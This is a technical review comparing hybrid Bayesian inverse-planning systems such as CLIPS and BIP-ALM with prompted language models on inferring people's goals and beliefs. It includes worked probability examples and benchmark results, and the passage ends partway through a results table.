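# Hybrid inverse-planning models and prompted language models compared on goal and belief inference

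## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour, and two ways to make a machine do it

Theory of mind is the ability to infer another agent's mental states, such as goals and beliefs, from what it does and says. Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to bring about, and belief inference means working out what they take to be true. People do both constantly. For example, when a woman crosses the kitchen with a dripping tea bag on a spoon, a friend leaning against the bin steps aside before she asks, having inferred that she wants to throw the tea bag away. If she heads instead for the corner where the bin stood until yesterday, the friend will also infer that she mistakenly believes it is still there, and may point to the new place.

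Psychologists probe belief inference with the false-belief test. In the Sally–Anne version, Sally puts a ball away and leaves, Anne moves it while she is gone, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is where she left it. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, report that children pass at about age four, although infants show some sensitivity to false beliefs earlier. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, observe that variants of Sally–Anne have also become the standard test for language models. They caution that slight changes to a story can change a model's score, and that the tests are static, so the model only watches and each question has a single right answer.

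An assistant needs to infer both the goals and the beliefs of the person it serves, and researchers have tried two ways to build systems that do this. One is to write an explicit model of how people act on their goals and beliefs, then use Bayes' rule to infer the goals and beliefs from the actions. Recent systems of this kind use a language model for some of the parts, which makes them hybrids. The other way is to use a prompted model, which is a language model given the scenario and asked for the answer. Hybrids take much more work to build, so it matters how much better they perform, and whether that advantage lasts as language models improve.

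### Running a planner backwards

A planner is an algorithm that computes good actions for a given goal in a given environment model, such as the route finder in a car. Inverse planning starts from the actions and infers which goal or belief would have led a roughly rational planner to produce them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) formulated this as a Bayesian calculation and compared its output with people's guesses about animated figures moving through mazes.

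Write $g$ for a candidate goal, $a_i$ for the agent's $i$-th action and $s_i$ for the state of the environment just before it. After $t$ actions, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees any actions. $P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$ is the action likelihood, the probability of the observed action if $g$ were the goal. The left-hand side is the posterior. The sign $\propto$ means the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to one. An observer who repeats the calculation after each action is doing online inference.

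Bayes' rule doesn't supply the action likelihoods. The usual source for those is the Boltzmann action rule, which *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) states in terms of path costs:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, C_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of the shortest path to $g$ that begins with action $a$. The agent favours lower-cost paths, and the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses actions at random, so an observer can learn nothing from watching it. At a very high $\beta$ it almost always takes the lowest-cost path. Baker and colleagues note that a high value fits a direct path very well but a meandering one very badly, while a low value fits most paths moderately well and none closely.

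### Two cupboards

Suppose someone stands midway between cupboards A and B, five steps from each, and the observer considers them equally likely goals. A step towards A makes the total cost 5 if A is the goal. If B is the goal, the same step has to be undone, and the total comes to 7. For a step towards B the figures are reversed. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of a step towards A is

$$\frac{e^{-5}}{e^{-5}+e^{-7}} = 0.88$$

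if A is the goal, and 0.12 if B is. Since the priors are equal, one step towards A gives P(A) = 0.88. On the next step the two options again differ in cost by 2 under either goal, so the odds in favour of A grow by the same factor of about 7.4, and P(A) reaches 0.98. These numbers depend heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the first step would have moved P(A) only from 0.50 to 0.55.

Speech adds one more factor to the calculation. Suppose that after the first step the person makes a remark with likelihood 0.3 if the goal is A and 0.6 if it is B. Multiplying gives 0.88 × 0.3 = 0.264 for A and 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072 for B. Dividing 0.264 by the sum of the two gives a P(A) of 0.79, down from 0.88. A is still more probable because the step favoured it by more than seven to one, while the remark favours B by only two to one. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues' assistant CLIPS combines a person's movements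 and instructions in this way (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024).

An observer cannot infer the true explanation if it is missing from the list of candidates. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An observer who considers only fixed destinations has to conclude that she is erratic, which in the model means a low $\beta$. An observer who allows goals to change can conclude that she changed her mind, and one who allows errands on the way can suppose that she has just posted a letter. In their first maze experiment, the model with changeable goals came closest to what people said.

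A second difficulty is computation, because the observer must solve a planning problem to find the cost $C_g$ of each candidate goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces this computation by assuming that the observed agent doesn't plan everything in advance. The simulated agent searches until a randomly drawn budget runs out, carries out the partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the agent's actions go beyond it. In a maze of doors, keys and gems, this took 0.86 seconds per step on average. A baseline that tried to solve the whole problem beforehand took 154 seconds and still hadn't converged.

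The assumption also changes how the observer interprets mistakes. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, then turns back for a different one. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent may undo its last move at random at any time, so a baseline built on that rule kept favouring the wrong gem after the agent turned back. The method with limited planning switched to the right gem, as did the human observers.

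### When the belief is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the person knows where things are. To drop that assumption, researchers model the agent's decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole world. The agent holds a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and updates it when it sees something new. It picks actions that make sense for its goal given that belief, whether or not the belief is true.

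Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, inverted this richer agent. For a single action $a$, with $o$ for what the agent sees and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for its belief before and after seeing it, their rule amounts to

$$P(b_0, b_1, g, o, s \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid b_1, g)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid s)\; P(b_0, g, s)$$

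The factors, from right to left, are the prior over beliefs, goals and situations; the probability that the agent sees $o$ from where it stands; how seeing $o$ changes its belief; and the likelihood of the action given the new belief and the goal.

The cupboard example shows why an observer has to infer goal and belief in a single calculation. A man is equally likely to want biscuits or tea. The tea is in cupboard B. The biscuits used to be in cupboard A, but his daughter moved them to B while he was out, and A is now empty. The observer thinks the man is as likely to have heard about the move as not. The man takes one step towards A.

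| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the step | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants biscuits, thinks they are in A | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Wants biscuits, knows they are in B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Wants tea | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The probability that he wants biscuits rises to 0.81, and most of that comes from the hypothesis in which he has a false belief. An observer who assumes that all his beliefs are true learns nothing about his goal from his step towards the empty cupboard, because both goals are in B and the step is equally odd under each. For that observer, the probability of biscuits stays at 0.50.

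People reason in much the same way. Baker and colleagues showed participants a student who leaves his office, walks past a Korean food truck, rounds a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected a Mexican truck round the corner, although there was none in the scene. The model produced the same inference. Over 73 scenes of this type, its output correlated with the average human judgement at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the researchers restricted the model to true beliefs, its output no longer correlated with people's belief judgements, and its correlation for desires fell to 0.72. This suggests that an assistant that only needs to infer goals would still do so less accurately if it ignored beliefs.

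### What a language model can take over

A model like this works where a researcher can list everything by hand, as with three trucks and two parking spots. An ordinary conversation or household offers no such list. Hybrids fill the gap by calling a language model, the backend model, for one or more of these jobs:

- Translating text into a formal model. A planner can't use a story; it needs states and actions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have the backend model extract them.
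- Proposing hypotheses. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write twenty candidate descriptions of what a diner might prefer.
- Estimating likelihoods. In CLIPS the backend model scores only how probable a sentence is, and a planner handles the actions. Gelpí and colleagues ask the backend model for the action likelihoods too.
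- Choosing the model's variables. Someone has to decide whether a question calls for beliefs, goals or both, and how far back to look. That is normally the researcher; AutoToM automates the choice.

Ordinary code usually still handles the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. Giving the backend model more of the other jobs lets a hybrid handle a wider range of situations, but also makes its answers depend more on that model's estimates. If the backend model estimates the action likelihoods, no separate planner checks them, so any errors carry into the posterior. Hybrids can therefore differ greatly in how much planning they contain.

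### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is direct, or zero-shot, prompting, in which the model gets the scenario and the question and returns an answer. Step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting also asks the model to write out its reasoning first. A reasoning model needs no such request, because its developer has trained it by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In that chain, the model may well propose rival hypotheses and roughly weigh them, which is an informal form of inverse planning. Unlike in a hybrid, nothing outside the model guarantees that it considers every hypothesis or weighs them consistently.

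A small experiment by Gelpí and colleagues shows what can go wrong. A diner starts in a room from which he can see an open Chinese restaurant. He walks past an open Mexican restaurant until he can see that the Japanese one is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese. The sensible reading is that he likes Japanese best, then Chinese, then Mexican. Each method used GPT-4o and assigned probabilities to the same twenty hypotheses. The hybrid put 48.4% on the sensible reading, step-by-step prompting 11.9%, and direct prompting 1.2%, below the 5% an even spread would give. Two more elaborate prompting schemes, ReAct and Reflexion, grew more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, the meal he ended up with. When the Japanese restaurant was open and he turned back anyway, the hybrid gave the Japanese-first reading only 0.3%, so it was responding to what the diner could see and not just to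 his route.

The gap is large, but the evidence is limited to one route, ten runs per method in each condition, and a non-reasoning backend model. It fairly illustrates how prompted models of that generation could fail, but is little guide to how newer ones perform.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers score these systems in three ways, and the ranking can depend on which they choose. The most common measure is how often the system's top choice is correct. It is the only one of the three that fits a prompted model that returns a single option. It ignores confidence, so a system that gives the right goal a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99.

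In their 2020 experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reported both how often a method ranked the true goal first and how much probability it gave that goal. The two measures favoured different methods on a task where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Three quarters of the way through, a Boltzmann-rule baseline with advance access to the agents' paths ranked the right word first in 96% of problems, compared with 91% for their own method. But the baseline gave the right word an average probability of only 0.45, compared with 0.90 for theirs. With the lower probability, an assistant may need to ask what the person wants before acting.

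However, overconfidence can raise a system's average on this measure if its favoured answer is right often enough. After one step towards cupboard A, the correct probability that A is the goal is 0.88. Over many such cases, a system that reports 0.88 averages 0.79, because it scores 0.88 when the goal is A and 0.12 when it is the other cupboard. A system that always reports 1.00 for A averages 0.88.

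The remaining measure is correlation with human judgements, where 1 means that the system's probabilities rise and fall in exact proportion to people's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 for their method and 0.51 for the baseline on their maze task, in a pilot with eight people and ten paths. Correlation suits questions with no certain answer, such as what the student believed about the trucks. But it rewards a system for reproducing people's errors, and a crude method can score well. In the food-truck study by Baker and colleagues, a rule based only on the direction of movement, with weights fitted to the participants' answers, matched the full model on beliefs (0.77 to 0.78). Yet most of the rule's predictions fell into two clusters, with little variation within either.

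## Ambiguous instructions in a puzzle world: CLIPS against GPT-4V

People leave a lot out of their instructions. Someone who asks "Can you hold that door?" rarely says which door, because the listener can see where they are heading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), a hybrid model that uses a person's movements to interpret such instructions and help them. They compared it with human raters, with cut-down versions of itself, and with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

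Most of the tests take place in Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle. The map contains four gems of different colours, often behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The person wants one of the gems. The assistant, a robot, can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but it can't pick up gems. Both players see the whole map, so the assistant has to infer the person's goal but not any false beliefs (LaBToM, a later hybrid that does infer beliefs, uses a similar gridworld). The person makes some moves and then gives one instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" on a map with three red keys.

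The other setting is VirtualHome, a household simulator where the goals are chores such as laying a table or collecting ingredients for a stew. In one problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the table needs three of each.

### The assistance game

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat these tasks as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and work towards the same goal. Their actions and utterances have costs. Only the person knows the true costs and the goal, which is defined as a set of states that count as success. The assistant sees only the state of the environment and what the person does and says. The game ends when the pair reach the goal or run out of time.

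In an ideal solution, each player's strategy would be the best response to the other's. The person would choose moves and words by anticipating how the assistant would interpret them, and the assistant would take this into account when interpreting them. Computing these strategies is intractable in general, and people may not actually reason this strategically.

CLIPS approximates the solution by fixing a model of the person in advance. The modelled person plans for themselves and the assistant as a team, and expects the assistant to do its part. They don't reason about what the assistant believes about them, which avoids endlessly nested beliefs. This reduces the problem to a POMDP in which the hidden part of the world is the person's goal.

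### From a sentence to a goal

CLIPS starts with every candidate goal equally likely and then goes through five steps:

1. For each goal, a planner computes a joint plan covering the person's actions and the assistant's. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each action. CLIPS doesn't fix the rationality parameter $\beta$, but spreads its belief over 33 values between 1/8 and 32.
2. CLIPS runs the plan forward and keeps the salient actions, meaning the ones a speaker is likely to mention. In the gridworld these are picking up a key, handing it over and unlocking a door. From up to three of them it builds a command, a short formal phrase such as "you hand me a key, and the key is red". The command gives the key's colour but not which key it is.
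3. The backend model estimates how probable the person's actual sentence is as a wording of each command. Its prompt contains 18 examples of commands paired with sentences.
4. CLIPS updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, using the likelihoods of the sentence and of the person's movements.
5. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain plausible.

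The likelihood of a sentence $u$ in state $s$, given a joint plan $\pi$, is a sum over the commands $c$ that could have produced it:

$$P(u \mid s, \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

The backend model supplies $P(u \mid c)$, and the rest comes from the planner and a fixed rule for choosing what to mention. The backend model does not receive the map, the goals or the person's movements.

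A command may mention only part of the plan, so a person who needs two keys could plausibly ask for only one. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key, although reaching the red gem takes two. CLIPS infers that the red gem is the goal and fetches both keys.

The last step matters when the goal stays uncertain. In another problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS assigns a higher probability to the blue gem than to the green one. Door 2 is the quickest way to the blue gem, but using the key there would put the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both, so CLIPS unlocks it. The researchers also tried an assistant that samples one goal from the posterior and follows the plan for it. That assistant opened Door 2 in 66% of runs.

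### Why the assistant must ignore its own moves

A joint plan also specifies what the assistant should do, so the assistant can mistake its own actions for evidence about the person's goal. Suppose the person is equally likely to want either of two gems. If they want gem A, the joint plan has the assistant fetch a key, so the probability that it stands still on a given turn is only 0.1. If they want gem B, they can manage alone, and the probability is 0.9. The assistant has been idle for two turns, waiting to learn the goal. If it counts its own idleness as evidence, the odds move to 81 to 1 in favour of gem B. It then concludes that the person doesn't need help and stays where it is.

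The error is to treat an action the assistant chose itself as though the person's plan had produced it. CLIPS therefore includes only the likelihood of the person's actions $a^h_t$:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{observations}) \;\propto\; P(g, \pi)\,\prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

(This leaves out factors that are the same for every goal.) The assistant's actions appear under Judea Pearl's do-operator, which is causal-inference notation for a variable that someone has set from outside. CLIPS accounts for how these actions change the state of the world but doesn't treat them as evidence about the goal.

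An outside observer watching two people cooperate, by contrast, should treat both people's actions as evidence. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had built a model of such an observer a year earlier, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), using GPT-3 to evaluate the instructions.

### Which red key?

In the problem with three red keys, the words "the red key" fit all three equally well. CLIPS infers which gem the person wants instead of resolving the phrase directly, and the plan for that gem determines the key.

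The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented likelihoods. In this example, the plans for the yellow and red gems involve handing over a red key, and the person's movements fit a route to the yellow or the green gem.

| Gem | Likelihood of the words | Likelihood of the movements | Posterior, words only | Posterior, movements only | Posterior, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
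| Red | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Blue | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Either kind of evidence alone leaves two gems about equally likely, but together they single out the yellow one. In the actual problem, CLIPS also concluded that the person wanted the yellow gem, and it picked up Key 2, which was on the way to that gem. An assistant that took the instruction literally might have fetched Key 1 or Key 4.

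Given the same request, GPT-4V reasoned that someone asking for a red key probably wants the red gem. It placed that gem behind a red door "labeled 1" and chose key 1. A key has to match the colour of its door, but the colour of the gem behind the door is unrelated.

### The experiment

The researchers wrote 30 gridworld problems and 25 VirtualHome problems. They varied whether the instruction was ambiguous or incomplete, whether it also mentioned what the speaker would do ("I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?"), and whether the goal stayed uncertain even with all the evidence. Ten of the VirtualHome problems had more than one instruction.

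For the gridworld, they also recruited 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 problems, giving 50 judgements per problem. The raters watched an animation of the person's moves, read the instruction, then ticked every gem they thought likely and the keys or doors the robot should deal with. Raters earned a bonus if their selection included the true gem, but the bonus shrank with each extra gem they ticked.

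CLIPS used two old OpenAI language models, curie (6.7 billion parameters) in the gridworld and davinci-002 in VirtualHome. Both are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers preferred base models because instruction-tuned models tend to put nearly all the probability on one wording. OpenAI withdrew curie in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the gridworld figures exactly, although the researchers expected davinci-002 to give similar ones.

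They compared CLIPS with two cut-down versions, one using only the instruction and the other only the person's movements. They also built literal listeners, which ignore the person's movements and goal. A literal listener lists the commands that the assistant could carry out in the current state, and a language model estimates which of them the instruction expresses. The "efficient" version then carries out the command with the least effort, for example by unlocking the nearest blue door, while the "naive" version picks any object that fits.

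The researchers tested GPT-4V only in the gridworld. Its prompt contained the instruction, the last frame of the animation and the rules that the raters had read. They ran it zero-shot at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output. In the published examples, GPT-4V wrote two paragraphs of reasoning before each answer, so CLIPS was compared with a model that reasoned before answering.

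### Results

In the table below, precision is the share of a system's chosen keys or doors that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it chose. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means reaching the gem took 26% more steps than with CLIPS.

| Gridworld | Probability on the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation with human goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
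| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |

A uniform guess over four gems would assign a probability of 0.25 to the true one. GPT-4V's 0.29 is within one standard error of that, so the experiment gives no good evidence that it inferred goals. CLIPS's 0.74 is probably closer to the best possible score than it looks, because some problems are designed to leave several gems plausible, and even a perfect observer couldn't be sure of the goal in those. The researchers mention only one gridworld problem on which CLIPS inferred the wrong goal.

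The figures for GPT-4V and CLIPS also measure slightly different things. GPT-4V named a gem instead of giving probabilities, so its 0.29 is roughly the share of problems on which it named the right one. If anything, the comparison understates CLIPS's lead, because its top choice was probably right more than 74% of the time.

The recall figure for GPT-4V, 0.37, is the researchers' later correction of the 0.26 published in the conference proceedings. The correction doesn't change the ranking or the goal inference results.

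CLIPS's goal judgements also correlated more strongly with the average human judgement (0.93) than the median rater's did (0.85). GPT-4V was often confident where people were unsure, and unsure where they were confident.

In VirtualHome, with 6 to 12 candidate goals per problem, CLIPS assigned the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that used only the instruction and 0.25 for the version that used only the movements. CLIPS fetched everything the person needed (recall 1.00), but also some things they didn't need (precision 0.87). GPT-4V was not tested in VirtualHome, so these results provide no evidence about prompted models.

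### Where the gain comes from

CLIPS's lead over GPT-4V can't come from its backend model, curie, which is far smaller and older than GPT-4V. It more likely comes from the planning around curie, and the literal listeners help show how much that planning contributes. Both the literal listeners and the instruction-only version of CLIPS use the person's sentence and ignore their movements, but the instruction-only version infers which joint plan, for which gem, would have led the person to say it. In the gridworld, this inference raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90 and recall from 0.54 to 0.83.

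That comparison is imperfect because the gridworld literal listener used a different language model, text-davinci-002. The researchers also simplified its input, so that "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" became "Can you get the blue key?", which removed a clue to the goal. The pattern was weaker in VirtualHome, where the instruction-only version had much better recall than the literal listener (0.96 against 0.70) but slightly worse precision (0.59 against 0.64).

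Adding the movements helped in both settings, and more than their own score would suggest. In the gridworld, the movements-only version scored 0.31, barely above chance, but adding movements to the instruction-only version raised its score from 0.55 to 0.74. Movements that fit several gems can still rule out the wrong reading of a sentence, as in the red key example.

An instruction helps most at the start, when the assistant has seen few actions and a wrong move would waste the most time. In the main experiment, CLIPS stopped updating its beliefs after the instruction, to match what the raters had seen. When all versions kept updating their beliefs while helping, the movements-only version's gridworld precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans went from 68% longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15% longer. In VirtualHome its plans were only 3% longer. The full CLIPS gained little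 in the gridworld because it had usually identified the goal already.

### What GPT-4V had to work with

CLIPS and GPT-4V received different inputs. CLIPS got a symbolic description with the exact position of every wall, key, door and gem, plus the full sequence of the person's moves. GPT-4V had to work all this out from a single image. The raters also had to interpret pictures, but they saw the moves as an animation.

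GPT-4V's published answers suggest that much of its difficulty was in reading the image. It referred to labels that weren't there, overlooked which gems were behind which doors, and misjudged what lay along a path. Its reasoning was often sensible given these misreadings. For example, its answers reflected the rule that the person needs a key of the right colour to open a door and reach the gem behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and suggested that a language model might do significantly better with a symbolic description of the map.

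They didn't test this, and none of their baselines separates perception from inference. The gap between 0.74 and 0.29 is therefore between a planner that has a perfect map and a 2023 vision model that struggled to read one. This matters to anyone who is choosing between the two as complete systems and can supply the map, but it is weak evidence that prompted models can't infer goals from actions and words.

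### What CLIPS can't do

CLIPS evaluates every candidate goal, plan and command, which is feasible with four gems or a dozen chores. The researchers acknowledge that this becomes infeasible once there are enough possibilities. They propose sampling methods that concentrate on the most promising hypotheses, as their 2020 method for inferring goals from actions does. Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025) reports that the 2020 method scales to hundreds of possible goals and runs faster than real time. Interpreting instructions is harder to scale because each extra kind of action or object also multiplies the commands a sentence might express.

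Much of the system is also specific to its two settings. The researchers decided by hand which actions count as salient and which combinations of them to exclude. In the gridworld, they gave CLIPS four possible sets of action costs, because people may differ in how much of the work they prefer to leave to the robot. In VirtualHome, the general-purpose planner was either too slow or too unstable, so they derived a formula for the remaining cost. Using CLIPS in a third setting would require making many of these choices again.

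CLIPS can't ask questions either. It chooses actions that minimise the expected cost under its current beliefs, without accounting for the value of learning more. In the gridworld problem where it inferred the wrong goal, the person had moved inefficiently towards the gem they wanted. CLIPS confidently carried out the wrong plan, whereas a human helper might have asked. The researchers suggest planning over future beliefs, so that the assistant can judge whether an answer would be useful enough to justify asking the question.

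### Newer models on the same maps

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have released the code, problems and animations, so other researchers could repeat the test with newer multimodal or reasoning models, but nobody appears to have published such a rerun. The closest substitute is *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), in which Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh adapted 16 of the CLIPS maps and wrote 20 new instructions for them. Eight of these instructions are clear, six leave out something necessary and six are ambiguous.

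The researchers tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model from Google, each with two prompts. The models received the map and the person's movements as text with coordinates, which removes most of the perception problem. The shorter prompt explains the game and walks through two example problems. The longer one has seven worked examples with written reasoning and adds rules, such as inferring the desired gem from the person's movements and words. Fifty-two students took the same test with the information in the shorter prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that identified the person's goal.

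| | Shorter prompt | Seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 |
| Students | 80 | – |

With the worked examples, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the students. When given the same information as the students, both scored lower, although the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o. Each scenario is worth five percentage points, so the scores of 85% and 80% differ by one answer. Saad and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens, which may have held back DeepSeek-R1, since reasoning models often need far more tokens.

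These percentages aren't directly comparable with CLIPS's 0.74. Saad and colleagues didn't run CLIPS, they used different instructions, eight of which are clear, and they measured the share of correct answers instead of a probability. Even so, their results make it hard to treat GPT-4V's near-chance score as typical of prompted models. GPT-4o, an ordinary prompted model, identified the person's aim in 17 of 20 scenarios when given a text map and some worked examples.

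The models still made mistakes that a planner would avoid. In one scenario the person stands by a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" Two red doors block the way to the gem, so the person needs two red keys. With both prompts, DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer key and wrongly described the other as blocked by walls. CLIPS had solved a problem of the same type by searching the map for a route.

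## Questions about people in a simulated home: MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM

CLIPS works because it has an exact map and a planner that can solve it. Inference is harder in a household, where someone walking around a kitchen could be looking for any of dozens of objects, and an observer has to piece the scene together from what it sees and what people tell it. In 2024, researchers published two sets of multiple-choice questions about such scenes, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, each with a new hybrid that uses a language model where CLIPS uses a planner. Both hybrids scored higher than the prompted models of the time, but the MMToM-QA hybrid did no better than guessing on MuMA-ToM.

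### One person looking for something

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated 134 videos for *MMToM-QA* of a simulated person searching an apartment for everyday objects. They made the videos in VirtualHome, a simulator that CLIPS's developers also used. The videos show an average of 36 actions each. Each of the 600 questions comes with a clip from one of these videos and a text that lists where things are and describes the person's actions. Each question has two possible answers, and one is much more likely than the other, though neither is certain.

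In one question, Emily walks into the kitchen, opens a cabinet, closes it and heads for another. According to the text, a cupcake is in the microwave, a wine glass is on a kitchen table, and the cabinets hold neither. Has she been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass? The video shows her passing the wine glass without picking it up, so the answer is the cupcake. Answering confidently requires the video to know that she passed the glass and the text to know where the cupcake is.

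Half of the questions are about beliefs. They suppose that the person wants a certain object and ask what the person thinks:

- True belief: the person is about to open a container that does hold the object. They probably think it is in there.
- False belief: the person is about to open a container that doesn't hold the object. They probably still think it is in there, or they wouldn't bother.
- Long-term belief: the person walked past a container some time ago, still hasn't found the object, and isn't going back to check. They probably think it isn't in there.

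The other half ask which of two objects the person wants:

- Goal with true belief: the person has already seen one object and left it, and is walking towards a container that holds the other. They probably want the second.
- Goal with false belief: the person is walking towards a container that holds one of the objects, but the question states that they don't think it is there. They probably want the other.
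- Goal with updated belief: the person opens a container and closes it again without taking anything. They probably want something that isn't inside.
- Goal with future actions: one of the objects is further along the person's path, so the test-taker has to foresee the rest of the search.

A planner produced the simulated person's moves. To write the questions, Jin and colleagues used a second program with access to the same planner. This program simulated what the person would do under each combination of goal and belief, and ruled out the combinations that didn't fit the person's moves. Each question pairs a combination that fit with one that was ruled out.

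The answer key is therefore a product of inverse planning, which could favour a hybrid. People agree with the key, though. Jin and colleagues recruited 180 participants to answer a sample of 120 questions. Participants scored 93.0% with both video and text, and the majority answer matched the key on every question. They scored 82.5% with only the text and 68.9% with only the video.

### BIP-ALM

Jin and colleagues' hybrid is called BIP-ALM (Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models). It answers a question in five steps:

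1. It converts the video into symbols. For each frame it builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and records which things are inside or close to which others.
2. GPT-4 converts the text into symbols of the same kind, such as In(apple, fridge) for a fact and "walk towards kitchen" for an action.
3. BIP-ALM merges the two. It matches the actions in the text to those in the video, cuts the video into one interval per action, and updates the facts at each interval. If the video and the text conflict, it keeps the text.
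4. It takes two hypotheses from the answer options, each a combination of goal and belief. It also works out, from what the person has seen so far, where they might still expect to find the object.
5. A small language model estimates the action likelihoods under each hypothesis, and BIP-ALM chooses the hypothesis with the higher posterior.

The comparison in the last step is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(g_1, b_1 \mid \text{observations})}{P(g_2, b_2 \mid \text{observations})} = \frac{P(a_t \mid g_1, b_1)\,P(b_1 \mid \hat b_{t-1}, s_t)}{P(a_t \mid g_2, b_2)\,P(b_2 \mid \hat b_{t-1}, s_t)} \times \prod_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \frac{P(a_\tau \mid g_1, \hat b_\tau)}{P(a_\tau \mid g_2, \hat b_\tau)}$$

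The subscripts on $g$ and $b$ mark the two hypotheses, and $\hat b_\tau$ is BIP-ALM's estimate of what the person believed at an earlier step $\tau$. The first fraction covers the latest action and how plausibly the person now holds the hypothesized belief. The product covers all the earlier actions. In a belief question both hypotheses have the same goal, so the product equals 1 and only the first fraction matters.

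For example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it without taking anything. The question is whether she wants a plate or a salmon. If she wants a plate, she is more likely to open the oven but less likely to close it empty-handed. BIP-ALM multiplied the likelihoods of the two actions under each goal and rated the salmon 1.32 times as likely as the plate. That gives the salmon a probability of only 0.57, but the benchmark gives this answer the same credit as a more confident correct one.

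The small language model in the last step was either GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, or Meta's LLaMA 2, with 7 billion. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned both on 20,000 examples from another 1,000 simulated videos. Each example gives the state of the apartment and the person's goal and belief, and the model learns to predict the person's next action. The training data contains no questions and answers. To answer a question, the method uses the model's predictions and Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal and belief from their actions.

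### Scores below chance

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the LLaMA 2 version of BIP-ALM, people, and two OpenAI models. GPT-4V received video and text, while GPT-4 received only the text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Question type | People | BIP-ALM | GPT-4V | GPT-4, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 95.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| False belief | 96.7 | 68.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
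| Long-term belief | 100 | 85.0 | 59.0 | 77.0 |
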